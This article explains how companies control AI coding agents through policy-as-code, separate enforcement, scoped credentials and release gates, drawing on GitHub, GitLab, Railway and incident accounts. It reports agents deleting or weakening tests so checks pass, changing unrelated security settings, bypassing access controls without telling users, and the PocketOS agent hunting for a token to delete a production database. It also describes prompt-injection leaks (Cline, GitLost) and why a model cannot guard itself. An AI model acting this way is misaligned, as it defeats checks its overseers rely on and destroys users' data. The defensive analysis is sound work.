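# DevOps controls for AI agents: policy-as-code, separate enforcement and release gates for autonomous software changes

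## How a software change reaches users, and what an agent alters

DevOps is a way of organising software work in which the people who write a program and the people who keep it running share responsibility for it, and automation does most of the routine work between writing a change and releasing it to users. Companies that work this way control changes with automatic tests, rules that a computer can check, approval by a second person, and release to a few users before everyone else. They built these controls for human developers and simple automation. AI agents now write much of the new code at some firms, and the same controls have to work for agents' changes too.

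The name DevOps joins "development" and "operations", which used to be separate departments. Engineers built a product, testers checked it, and support staff then kept the finished program running, on the assumption that it would not change much. That assumption suits a payroll system better than a website whose owner wants to change it every day. From 2009, the DevOps movement pressed the two departments to work together and to do the difficult parts of the job (integrating, testing and deploying) early and often, while faults were still small. Teams could not do this by hand several times a day, so they wrote scripts to do it and built many of the controls into those scripts.

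### The path of a change

A repository stores a program's source code, along with every earlier version of each file and a record of who changed what. A developer works on a separate copy, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which proposes the change for checks and review before it enters the main version.

Opening the pull request starts the automated tests, which are small programs that run part of the application and compare the result with the expected one. A test might create an order for two items and check that the total is right. Other checks run alongside the tests, such as scans for passwords left in the code or for outside packages (ready-made components that other people publish) with known security holes. A colleague reads the change and approves it or asks for corrections. After approval, the merge makes the change part of the main version. The build step then turns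 the source code and its outside packages into something a server can run, and deployment puts the result into production, meaning the servers that customers use.

A pipeline is the automated sequence that tests, builds and deploys a change. A gate is a point in the pipeline that a change cannot pass until it meets a stated condition. The most common gate is a repository setting that blocks merging while any test fails. Microsoft's *DevOps Playbook for the Agentic Era* (2026), a guide for engineering managers, lists required reviews, passing checks and merge restrictions among the things a team should have in place before it uses agents widely.

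Some conditions are too specific for a simple setting, so companies use policy-as-code, which means writing rules in a machine-readable language that software enforces. Engineers keep these rules under version control and test them like any other code. The standard example is a cloud storage bucket, a container for files on a cloud provider's machines, which one wrong setting can open to the whole internet. A handbook rule against public buckets relies on employees remembering it, whereas a program can check each new configuration against a coded rule and block a public bucket before it takes effect. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source cloud software, uses the public bucket as an example of a "guardrail", its term for a hard stop rather than advice (CNCF, 2026).

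Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may both make a change and approve it. The rule is older than computing. In an accounts office, the clerk who enters a supplier's bill does not also sign the payment. Likewise, the author of a pull request cannot approve it. This prevents one careless or dishonest person from causing a loss alone.

### What makes an agent different from a script

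An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing its own steps and using tools to carry them out. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, sends it the task and a list of tools, carries out the model's requests, such as "open this file" or "run the tests", and adds the results to the model's next input. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the harness stops it. Some companies use "harness" more broadly. GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook*, the internal guide of a company that sells a software development platform, also counts the instruction files, the pipeline's checks and the weekly clean-up jobs as parts of the harness.

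In the workflow GitLab describes, the agent fetches the issue (the ticket that sets out the task), works on a plan with a person, and writes the code. Automated checks then run, and the agent revises the code if a check fails or a problem turns up in review. At the highest of GitLab's five levels of autonomy, people set the architecture and the quality standard, and the agent does everything else.

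Pipelines were already heavily automated before agents, and a deployment script can also take down a website. But someone writes the script's commands in advance, so a reviewer who has read them can predict fairly well what will happen when it runs. An agent chooses its steps at run time, and the same instruction may lead it to edit two files today and eleven tomorrow. A reviewer who reads the instruction knows what was requested but can't predict much about what the agent will do.

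Scripts and agents also take different inputs. A script typically needs a version number and a server name. An agent reads the ticket and its comments, the documentation of outside packages, error messages and sometimes web pages, much of it written by strangers. A language model receives both its instructions and this material as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

An agent can revise and retest a change dozens of times in an afternoon, whereas a developer whose change fails a test for the fifth time gets tired or asks a colleague. GitLab advises its staff to keep out of the agent's loop because they are its slowest part. Gates therefore face more repeated attempts than they usually did with human authors. Suppose an agent cannot do a task properly and the tests wrongly pass one bad attempt in a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of fifty gets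 through would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance could be lower or higher. An agent may repeat the same failing idea, or it may use each error message to work out what would pass.

### Three ways to go wrong

In the simplest kind of failure, the agent tries to do what the user wanted and gets it wrong. People do this too, but some of the agent's mistakes are unusual. Microsoft mentions agents that add a new caching system where the team already has a standard one, and agents that request outside packages that don't exist in any public registry. Invented package names are a security problem because an attacker can publish a malicious package under one of them, and a build that should have failed can then install it.

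An agent can also do harm because an attacker has manipulated it. In a prompt injection, the attacker places text where an agent will read it, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Microsoft lists code comments and issue descriptions as places where such text can appear. An agent that reads a bug report telling it to copy the company's passwords into a public file may do so, whereas a human developer would dismiss the instruction or report it.

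In the last kind, the agent pursues its task by means nobody authorised. No outsider is involved, and the agent may well achieve the goal the user stated. GitLab describes agents deleting tests so that the remaining ones pass, which it calls "a known failure mode", though it does not say how often this happens. It recommends a gate that blocks any change that reduces the number of tests. Microsoft describes agents that interpret a task broadly and change unrelated deployment scripts or security settings.

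That last example is close to an honest mistake, and it can be impossible to tell from the outside whether an agent misunderstood its task or overstepped it. The distinction is still worth keeping because the two kinds of failure defeat different controls. A good test catches many honest mistakes, but it can't be relied on if the agent is free to rewrite it.

### How much code this concerns

The best-known figures are reported by companies about themselves. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, said that AI generated 75 per cent of Google's new code in April 2026, with engineers approving it, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the share for 2024 at 25 per cent. The figure covers all AI-generated code, some of which may not come from agents; Pichai described the move to agents as still under way. In October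 he told investors that teams on Chrome, Ads and Search had used a new model to ship 35 per cent more code with 30 per cent fewer errors, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Those figures are also self-reported, and they measure the teams' output rather than the share of code written by AI.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports higher shares. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, said that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for selling stock to the public, with the American securities regulator. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports from the filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of contributions to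 the company's code in September. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports the same share from an amended version of the filing.

As Infobae points out, the prospectus does not define a "contribution", and Anthropic acknowledges in it that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the contribution figure, because it sells the coding agent involved. Code volume is an even less reliable guide. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For the third quarter, the filing gives an average of more than 45 times the 2024 level, though this may not be the same measure.

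Two AI developers do not represent the whole industry, either. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the share across all companies. The closest figure it found comes from a survey by Sonar, a vendor of code-checking tools, in which 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025.

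What happens to the extra code matters more for controls, and there is independent evidence on this. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the study compares the change at each adopter with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. After agents arrived, lines of code rose by 30 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). The rate at which firms completed whole features showed no statistically significant change. Any gain was hard to detect, though this does not prove there was none.

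Much of the extra work was held up at review. The average time from opening a pull request to merging it grew by 49 per cent, reviewers wrote 35 per cent more comments on each one, and the share they sent back for corrections nearly doubled. Some of that could reflect reviewers being stricter with code they knew a machine had written, though Chen and Stratton's explanation involves both the quality and the quantity of the code. Their data end in March 2026, and better models have come out since. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it, but it was already one at the firms in this sample.

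### The proposal

Microsoft, GitLab, CNCF and others propose, with variations, to apply companies' existing controls to agents. Software outside the model enforces written rules, a party other than the author approves the change, and a staged release limits the damage from any harmful change that passes the earlier controls. GitLab summarizes this as "Prompts are suggestions. CI is a gate", where CI (continuous integration) means the automatic checks on every change.

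A gate is attractive because it does not depend on the model behaving well. It blocks a public storage bucket whether the agent made a mistake, followed an attacker's text or chose the bucket as a shortcut. The main doubt is whether the old gates work without the human judgement that used to accompany them. Microsoft observes that a checklist of passing tests worked when a person who understood the business was behind every change, and that this judgement disappears when an agent writes the code. Passing tests are also weaker evidence if the agent wrote them. The proposal's supporters disagree about how far to keep agents away from the controls themselves. CNCF expects agents to translate legal and security requirements into guardrails and deploy them, which would mean agents writing rules that bind other agents, or themselves.

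### An invented example: the slow invoice page

At a hypothetical online shop, customers with long order histories wait nine seconds for their invoice page to load, and several have complained in the comments on a public issue. A developer asks an agent to make the page faster. The agent can read the repository and the issue, run the tests and open a pull request.

The agent's change has three parts. It adds an index to the invoice table so that the database can find one customer's invoices without reading every row. It also adds an outside package that stores a finished copy of each page, so the server does not have to rebuild the page on every visit. The stored copies cause an existing test to fail because it checks that a new payment shows on the invoice immediately, so the agent edits the test to allow a sixty-second delay.

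Any of these changes might be good engineering, but building an index on a large table can delay new orders while the database works through the rows. The package comes from a public registry, and nobody at the shop has heard of its author. The agent has not asked whether the shop and its accountants would accept the sixty seconds. It opens the pull request under the title "Speed up invoice page", and every test passes.

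## Separating the agent that proposes from the software that enforces

At the invented online shop, the agent opened its own pull request, so it held a credential that could write to the repository. Anyone who took control of the agent, perhaps through a comment on the public issue, could also have used that credential. A better model might make such takeovers rarer, but the central design in agent control takes the credential away from the agent.

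The agent produces only a proposal, a piece of data such as "open a pull request with this title and these edits". Separate software checks the proposal against written rules. If it passes, another component applies it, using a write permission that the agent never has. An attacker who controls the agent can make it propose anything, but only proposals that the rules allow are applied. A harmful proposal that breaks no rule still goes through.

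### The reference monitor

The idea is about fifty years older than coding agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, because separate machines cost too much. Many of these people wrote and ran their own programs, and any user might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented the approach that a panel of specialists favoured, called a reference monitor. The monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson drew the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations, such as "read" or "write", in the cells.

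The panel attached three requirements to it:

- The monitor must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism, and someone has to verify them too.
- It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter the monitor can make it approve anything.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being able to prove the mechanism correct.

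Anderson showed how GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed all three. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not cover everything done on the user's behalf. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. A number of test attacks had also succeeded, so it was not tamper-proof.

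An agent is much like the user the panel worried about. It has legitimate access, it can usually write and run programs, and someone hostile may be directing it. Anderson noted that a system could reduce the danger by offering users a fixed set of transactions instead of general programming, though a hostile user could still look for flaws by feeding those transactions odd input. Giving an agent a "create pull request" tool instead of a general command line reduces the danger in the same way, but someone hostile directing the agent could still probe that tool for flaws.

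The analogy is limited because a reference monitor decides whether a user may perform an operation on a resource, not whether the operation is sensible. Just as a clerk with permission to edit a file can fill it with nonsense, an agent with permission to propose code can propose bad code, and this is much of the difficulty with agents.

### Strict rules, fuzzy rules and "Pretty Please"

Modern access-control systems divide the monitor's work further. An enforcement point holds a request while a policy engine checks it against the rules and returns allow or deny. The rules are stored separately, so engineers can change them without rewriting the application. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, argues that this arrangement still suits AI systems, but that many developers have abandoned it for something much weaker.

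Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, sorts policies along three dimensions. The first is how precisely the policy is defined. "Remove social security numbers" is strict, while "prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy, because people disagree about what counts as hateful. The second is the kind of enforcement. Hard enforcement uses deterministic software, which always gives the same answer to the same request. Soft enforcement relies on a model to comply or to judge, so it can fail unpredictably. The third is where enforcement happens, which might be in the model itself, at the connection to a tool, or on the machine the agent runs on.

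Hard enforcement suits a strict rule, and soft enforcement suits a fuzzy one if nothing better exists. Baracaldo objects to enforcing a strict rule softly when hard enforcement was available, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her main example is an agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Databases have long been able to block deletions from accounts that lack permission, but according to Baracaldo, the rule in this case existed only as a request to the model.

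People put rules in prompts because anyone can add one in a minute, and it usually seems to work. Baracaldo cites a study of agents that met ordinary errors, such as a missing file, with no attacker involved. Of the runs that hit a simulated error, 64.7 per cent led to dangerous actions such as getting around access controls, and in over half of these failures the agent never told the user. The experimenters planted the errors, so this is not a failure rate for everyday work, but it shows that a prompt rule can fail without any hostile text. In another experiment she cites, a single attack method defeated four agents whose access rules were in their prompts, as well as three guard systems that used models to check an agent's actions, so adding a second model is not enough for hard enforcement.

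She doesn't object to writing rules into a prompt as guidance. An agent that knows it can't merge its own work will waste less time trying. But she argues that a company should not rely on the prompt to stop the merge.

Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *A2AS* that outside guards slow an application down, add dependencies and may force its builders to restructure it. Their framework includes "codified policies", which engineers version and test like code but then put into the prompt for the model to follow. The framework also inspects tool calls in ordinary software, but the codified policies themselves work only through the prompt. A company can therefore keep its rules in version control and still rely on the model to obey them. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier defences of this kind depended on the model's own reasoning, which made protection uneven from one model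 to the next. Their objection about delay has some force for a chat assistant that must answer in a second, but much less for a pipeline, where the tests may take several minutes anyway.

Some policies can only be enforced by methods that don't guarantee a result. Baracaldo's example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. Researchers are still working out what counts as sycophancy, and the available remedies change the model's behaviour without guaranteeing that it complies. Similarly, software can't fully enforce a rule such as "Do not weaken the tests", because no program can tell in general whether an edited test still protects what customers rely on. Engineers can have software enforce the part of a rule that it can check strictly, as GitLab does with a gate that blocks any drop in the number of tests, and leave the rest to a model or a person. Baracaldo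 also describes an intermediate method, in which software breaks a complicated instruction into small steps, checks the model's work on each one, and has the model redo any step that fails.

Hard enforcement guarantees only that software applies a rule as written, so it doesn't protect against a bad rule. Conseca, a system in Baracaldo's survey, has a language model write a policy for each new task and then enforces that policy deterministically, even if the policy is bad.

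### GitHub's version, step by step

GitHub has published a detailed account of a design that separates proposing changes from applying them. Its Agentic Workflows feature runs agents inside GitHub Actions, the company's pipeline service. A team writes a plain-text description of a job, such as sorting new issues or fixing documentation, and an agent does it unattended.

In *Under the hood*, GitHub's engineers assume that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels, and misuse the channels it has. They needed special measures because everything in an ordinary Actions job shares one trust domain. Every process can see the same passwords and reach the same network, which is convenient for ordinary scripts.

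GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes three layers of defence. The lowest, the substrate, consists of a virtual machine and containers, which are sealed-off compartments for running programs. It should contain the agent even if the agent runs arbitrary code. Above it, the configuration layer determines which components exist, which credentials each one receives and which internet addresses the agent can reach. The planning layer, at the top, divides the work into stages and sets what data may pass from one to the next. Each layer limits the damage when a layer above it fails, but a failure in the substrate can undo all three.

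Before the agent starts, a compiler turns the team's text file into an ordinary Actions pipeline, rejecting malformed settings and fixing the exact version of each reusable component. In strict mode, it does not allow the agent's job any write permission. When somebody opens an issue that triggers the workflow, other software checks that person's role and cleans the text. It disables mentions of other users, strips invisible control characters, removes links to unapproved sites and cuts anything over half a megabyte. A plain English instruction to do something harmful can still get through these checks.

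The agent then starts in its own container with a token that can only read from GitHub. A separate proxy holds the credential for the model provider and forwards the agent's calls to the model. A gateway does the same for credentials to outside tools, and a firewall blocks every internet address that is not on the team's list. GitHub acknowledges that these restrictions make the agent less useful. Coding agents need compilers and other programs, so its engineers give the agent access to much of the host machine's file system, mostly read-only, and hide selected parts.

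When the agent tries to open a pull request, it calls a tool that appears to do so. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, the tool checks that the request has the right form, adds a line to a file and reports success to the agent. The repository has not changed yet. After the agent finishes, the pipeline passes the file to a separate job, which holds the write permission.

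That job runs a fixed sequence of steps. It checks the form of each request again and counts the requests of each type. If the team allowed three new issues and the agent asked for ten, the job rejects the whole batch. It then cleans the text, filters links against the approved sites, confirms that the team has allowed the target repository, and resolves references between requests. It contacts GitHub to make the change last, and only if the request has passed every earlier step. The specification also recommends a separate job for each type of write, so that a job that creates issues cannot write to pull requests.

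The design best meets the first of Anderson's requirements, because the agent's own token can't write, so every write has to pass through the checks. It meets the second fairly well, because the checking job runs elsewhere and starts after the agent has stopped. One exception is a component GitHub also describes that holds a token and works in folders the agent can edit, so it needs extra safeguards against planted folders.

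GitHub cannot meet the third requirement because it has to trust the processor, the operating-system kernel, the container software, the firewall, the proxy, the gateway and the compiler. A modern Linux kernel alone is many times the size of the system that Anderson's panel considered too large to verify. Companies accept these components because many people have used and attacked them for years, which is weaker assurance than the panel asked for.

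### A model checking a model

Between the agent's job and the write job, GitHub's sequence runs a detection job that looks for leaked passwords, malicious code and actions outside the workflow's scope. Unlike the other checks, this job is itself an AI agent by default, as GitHub explains. It has a security-focused prompt and runs on the same engine as the workflow. If it finds a threat, the pipeline stops before anything reaches the repository.

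The gate blocks any write that lacks a "safe" verdict, but a model produces that verdict, so it is not a hard guarantee. Baracaldo advises against this use of one model for both agents, concluding that "the same model cannot guard itself". GitHub does separate the agents in other ways. The detection agent has no write permission and sees only the files the first agent left behind, not its live state. However, those files include the workflow's original context, so text written by an attacker may also reach the detection agent.

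The shared engine matters because the same hostile comment may fool both agents. Suppose, for illustration, that a comment has a one in ten chance of fooling the working agent and the same chance of fooling the detection agent. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in a hundred gets past both. If whatever fools the first also fools the second, one in ten does, and the second check adds nothing. Two copies of one model probably fall somewhere between these cases, and GitHub's documentation gives no measurement of how often they fail together.

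Teams can add conventional scanners to the detection job, such as ones that search for credentials or match known patterns of insecure code. These scanners apply fixed rules to the problems they recognise. Judging whether a change is malicious in some new way is less clear-cut, so a model's opinion is still useful there, as long as nobody treats it as a guarantee.

### What GitHub leaves uncovered

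GitHub assumes that nobody has broken the hardware or the encryption, and it does not address covert channels, in which a program leaks information through something like the timing of its actions. For the threats it does address, GitHub states what risk remains after the controls are applied.

| Threat | Main controls | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Limits on the type and number of writes; text cleaning | Plausible but inappropriate content within the limits |
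| Changes to the workflow's settings | A comparison with a stored fingerprint before each run | Anyone who takes over the source repository can rewrite the workflow |
| Leaked credentials | Masking of known secrets; pattern scans | New or disguised formats |
| Excessive use of resources | Caps on number, size and time | Heavy use within the caps |
| Writes to other repositories | Lists of allowed targets | Lists that allow too much |
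| False data in memory shared between runs | Separate storage for each level of trust | A compromised machine can alter the stored data directly |
| Planted folders that mislead a component with a token | A trusted list of folders, which takes precedence over searching | An allowed write may draw on the wrong folder |
| Private data reaching public places | A default block on such flows | Teams outside strict mode can switch the block off |

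Much of the last column describes configuration mistakes, which a team can find and correct. The first row is harder to address, because an agent under an attacker's influence can open one well-formed pull request, in the right repository, with a subtle flaw. No step in the write job would stop that, and GitHub's suggested remedies are monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review.

### Two cases from 2026

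Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, built a different arrangement directly on GitHub Actions. In December 2025 it set up a workflow in which an agent running on Claude sorted incoming issues in its public repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent that read it could run commands. According to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the workflow's job could only read the code and write to issues. A separate job, which built a release every night, held the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

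Cline had given the two jobs separate permissions, but they shared a cache, where GitHub Actions keeps files to speed up later runs. Anyone who controlled the first job could use the cache to influence the second and so reach the publishing credentials. Anderson's panel warned in 1972 that security added to a finished system has little chance of working. The shared cache illustrates this, because GitHub built Actions for jobs that don't need protection from one another.

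On 17 February 2026, an unauthorised party used Cline's publishing token to release an altered version of its command-line package. The altered version was available for about eight hours and also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent, on the user's machine. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (grith.ai blog, 2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads, a figure that Cline's own account does not include. Cline found no other change to the package and describes the effect on users as low, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

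Better separation would have closed the route, but Cline also had time to prevent the release. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, and Rizwan acknowledges that the company acted only after Khan made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within half an hour, but deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. It has since stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials and no longer uses long-lived tokens to publish the package.

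The second case, a demonstration by researchers, concerns GitHub Agentic Workflows itself. In July, Noma Labs disclosed a vulnerability it named GitLost. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), an outsider could obtain data from a private repository by posting one issue in a public one. The agent read the private repository and put the contents in a public comment. The workflow allowed the agent to post comments, so this broke no rule on writing. The workflow did not separate access to private material from the ability to post publicly.

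Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to a misconfigured workflow, whereas The Next Web's *‘GitLost’: researchers tricked GitHub’s AI agent into leaking private repos* relays the researchers' view that no code change can fix the problem. Both can be right, because nobody knows how to make a model ignore every hostile instruction, but a team can withhold private repositories from an agent that reads public issues. GitHub's October specification blocks private data from flowing to public places by default, with the exception in the last row of the table.

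### The invoice page: propose, check, apply

Suppose the example shop runs its agent in a design like GitHub's. The agent reads the issue and all its comments, edits a copy of the code and runs the tests. It then asks to open a pull request called "Speed up invoice page". This request only produces a file containing the new index, the edited test and the outside package, although the agent receives a message that it succeeded.

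The checking software confirms that the agent has asked for one pull request, in the shop's own repository, and that the text contains no recognisable password. It could also detect from the edits that the change modifies an existing test and adds a package, but the shop has not yet written a rule about either. The detection model checks for back doors and leaked secrets, and finds a caching package that looks like hundreds of others. It cannot determine whether the accountants can accept an invoice that is sixty seconds out of date.

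The write job then opens the pull request. It needs write access to the repository to create a branch, so the shop also needs a setting that stops anyone from changing the main version directly. If a stranger's comment had persuaded the agent to push straight to the main version, the agent would have had no credential to do so. The pull request contains the index, the weakened test and the unknown package exactly as the agent wrote them.

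## Giving the agent its own identity and limited permissions

An agent that cannot write to the repository still needs access to read code, run tests, download packages and perhaps query a database. The systems involved allow or refuse each request based on the account that makes it, so a company has to decide whether the agent uses the account of the developer who gave it the task or its own.

Cloudflare's *Securing non-human identities* distinguishes the principal, the credential and the policy. The principal is the person or program that makes a request. The credential proves the principal's identity. For a program, it is often a token, a long string of characters that works like a password. The policy sets out what the principal may do. If an agent runs with a developer's credential, other systems treat it as the developer and apply the policy written for her.

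### The developer's account or a separate one

Letting an agent use the developer's account takes almost no setup. Railway, a company that hosts other firms' applications, offers agents a set of tools for managing those applications, and by default the tools reuse the login already on the developer's machine. They do not accept the Railway tokens with the narrowest permissions, because Railway requires a user identity for billing and audit trails. That requirement is reasonable, since a named person can answer questions about a deletion. But a log that records only the developer's name doesn't show whether she or her agent deleted a service.

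If the agent has a separate account from the developer's, an administrator can tell their actions apart, give the agent fewer permissions than the developer has, and disable it without locking her out. The company has to set up the account, record who is responsible for it, and remove it once nobody uses it. The separation is of little use if the agent runs on the developer's laptop and can read the file that stores her login.

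Delegation is a compromise between the two. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a user grant a program limited access without giving it a password. According to Railway's instructions for agents, the user chooses which workspaces or projects to share, and the program can request viewer, member or admin access to them. The access token expires after an hour, and the user can revoke one program's access without affecting the others.

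A delegated grant cannot exceed the user's own role, which is little protection if the user is an administrator. Railway's *Changelog #0303* (2026) announced that enterprise customers can restrict staff to particular projects. This should also restrict any agent acting on those staff members' behalf.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and customer records. An AI agent deleted its production database on 24 April 2026 (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The company's founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system where a company tries out changes before customers see them.

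The agent ran into a mismatched credential and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway. It had no token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. Crane says he had no warning that it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API, the interface programs use to send commands to Railway.

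The agent then sent a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database. Railway's API did not ask for confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway stored in the same volume. The newest copy he could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but on Saturday morning rental firms had no record of the customers arriving for cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

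In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, employee Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume. But he says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster. Railway recovered the data, and Crane shared the news on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway has since extended the dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to deletions through the API.

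The two accounts also conflict over whether Railway tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it had an administrator's full powers. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed, but that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. He conceded that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious.

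Each of them is partly right. Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, lists tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace, or one environment within a project. A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion. But the documentation lists no token restricted to one kind of operation. If PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live service, even the narrowest suitable token would have covered the production environment and probably allowed deletion of its volumes.

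When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's account of its action need not describe what led to it. The rule the agent quoted was also narrower than Crane suggests. It prohibited destructive commands in git, the version-control system, and did not explicitly cover disks at a hosting company. A broader rule might have helped, but the agent would still have held a token that could delete the database. Crane concluded that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system.

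### What the written permission leaves out

Suppose a senior engineer needs to delete a database about once a year, so her company gives her written permission to delete any database at any time. In practice, she checks the name twice, and if a login fails she asks a colleague rather than searching unrelated files for another password. The company relied on these unwritten habits when it decided the permission was safe, but they don't transfer to an agent that inherits it.

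Abdelwahab similarly argues that a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. People also understand the difference between production and staging, even where an API treats them alike. A person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make the damage worse. These observations come without figures from an employee of a company that had reason to emphasise the agent's part in the deletion. But the PocketOS agent did move from a login problem to deleting a disk without establishing which environment the disk served.

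People make mistakes with the same permissions. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway customer reported losing production data after deleting the wrong volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. That customer meant to delete a volume but picked the wrong one, and restraint does little to prevent such a slip. It does usually stop a person from deleting a disk to solve a login problem.

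The dispute over an interruption at Amazon concerns the same distinction. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, had trouble with Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. The Financial Times, citing employees, reported that AI had caused the interruption. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, not AI. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

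Amazon also said that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected Amazon Web Services. Amazon has since required peer review for production access. Its statement omits what the role allowed and which tool made the damaging change, so outsiders cannot use it to settle the dispute.

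Both explanations can be true, because the tool determines what happens within the limits set by the role, but they suggest different repairs. If the misconfigured role is the whole explanation, Amazon can restore the permissions the engineer was supposed to have. If an AI tool took a step that its user would not have taken, the engineer's correct permissions may still be too broad for the tool. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same change by hand, but that doesn't establish how likely a person was to make it.

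### Limiting what a credential can do

The usual starting point is least privilege, the principle that each person or program gets only the permissions its job requires. It limits the damage from a mistake, a prompt injection or a shortcut, because the agent still can't do anything its account doesn't permit. But an agent with few permissions will sometimes stop halfway through a legitimate task and wait for a person to grant it another permission. If that happens ten times a day, staff will be tempted to grant every permission at once.

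How narrowly a company can limit an agent's access also depends on the token settings its platform offers. GitLab's *Customer Feedback* describes a test version of tokens that can be limited to particular projects and to read or write access for each type of resource, such as issues or pipelines. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) describes ready-made tokens for read-only access or for use in a pipeline. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a Railway customer posting as dimau asked for a read-only token and learned that Railway had none. The accepted answer suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, an approach that PocketOS had already tried and that Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement.

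Removing dangerous tools from the agent's list is not enough either. Railway left deletion out of an earlier version of its agent tools to reduce the chance of an agent destroying something. But the PocketOS agent did not need a deletion tool, because it could run an ordinary command with the token it had found. If an agent can run commands, its credentials effectively determine what it can do.

A credential can also grant more access than its issuer intended. On 20 October 2026, an outside attacker partly escaped the isolation around a build at Railway and read a credential belonging to the build servers. According to Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, Railway intended this credential only for completing builds, including tasks such as uploading the results, but the internal system that scheduled build tasks also accepted it. The attacker used that system to read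 records of other builds, some of which contained secrets.

The attacker then found other routes. In total, the attack exposed secrets from at most 1.85 per cent of workspaces, or about 100,000. Cooper and colleagues believe the attacker was after credentials for AI providers. No customer's agent caused the attack, but the same weakness would matter if an agent held the credential. Each system that receives a credential has to check both whether it is genuine and what it is for.

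### Credentials that expire with the task

A credential that expires when the task ends is useless to an agent that finds it in an old file months later. The PocketOS token was long-lived, and nobody had removed it from the disk. Expiry also helps when a company has not noticed that a credential was stolen. At Railway, the attacker broke out of the build at 07:28 UTC, an alert reached an engineer at 13:58, and the company replaced the credential at 17:28. A stolen one-hour credential would have expired long before the alert, although an attacker who still had access to the server might have read its replacement.

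Replacing credentials by hand depends on having a complete list of them. In May, attackers reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, through a compromised software package. The company then believed it had replaced every credential involved, but acknowledged in its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* that it had not. If the remaining credentials had expired automatically, the incomplete list would have mattered less.

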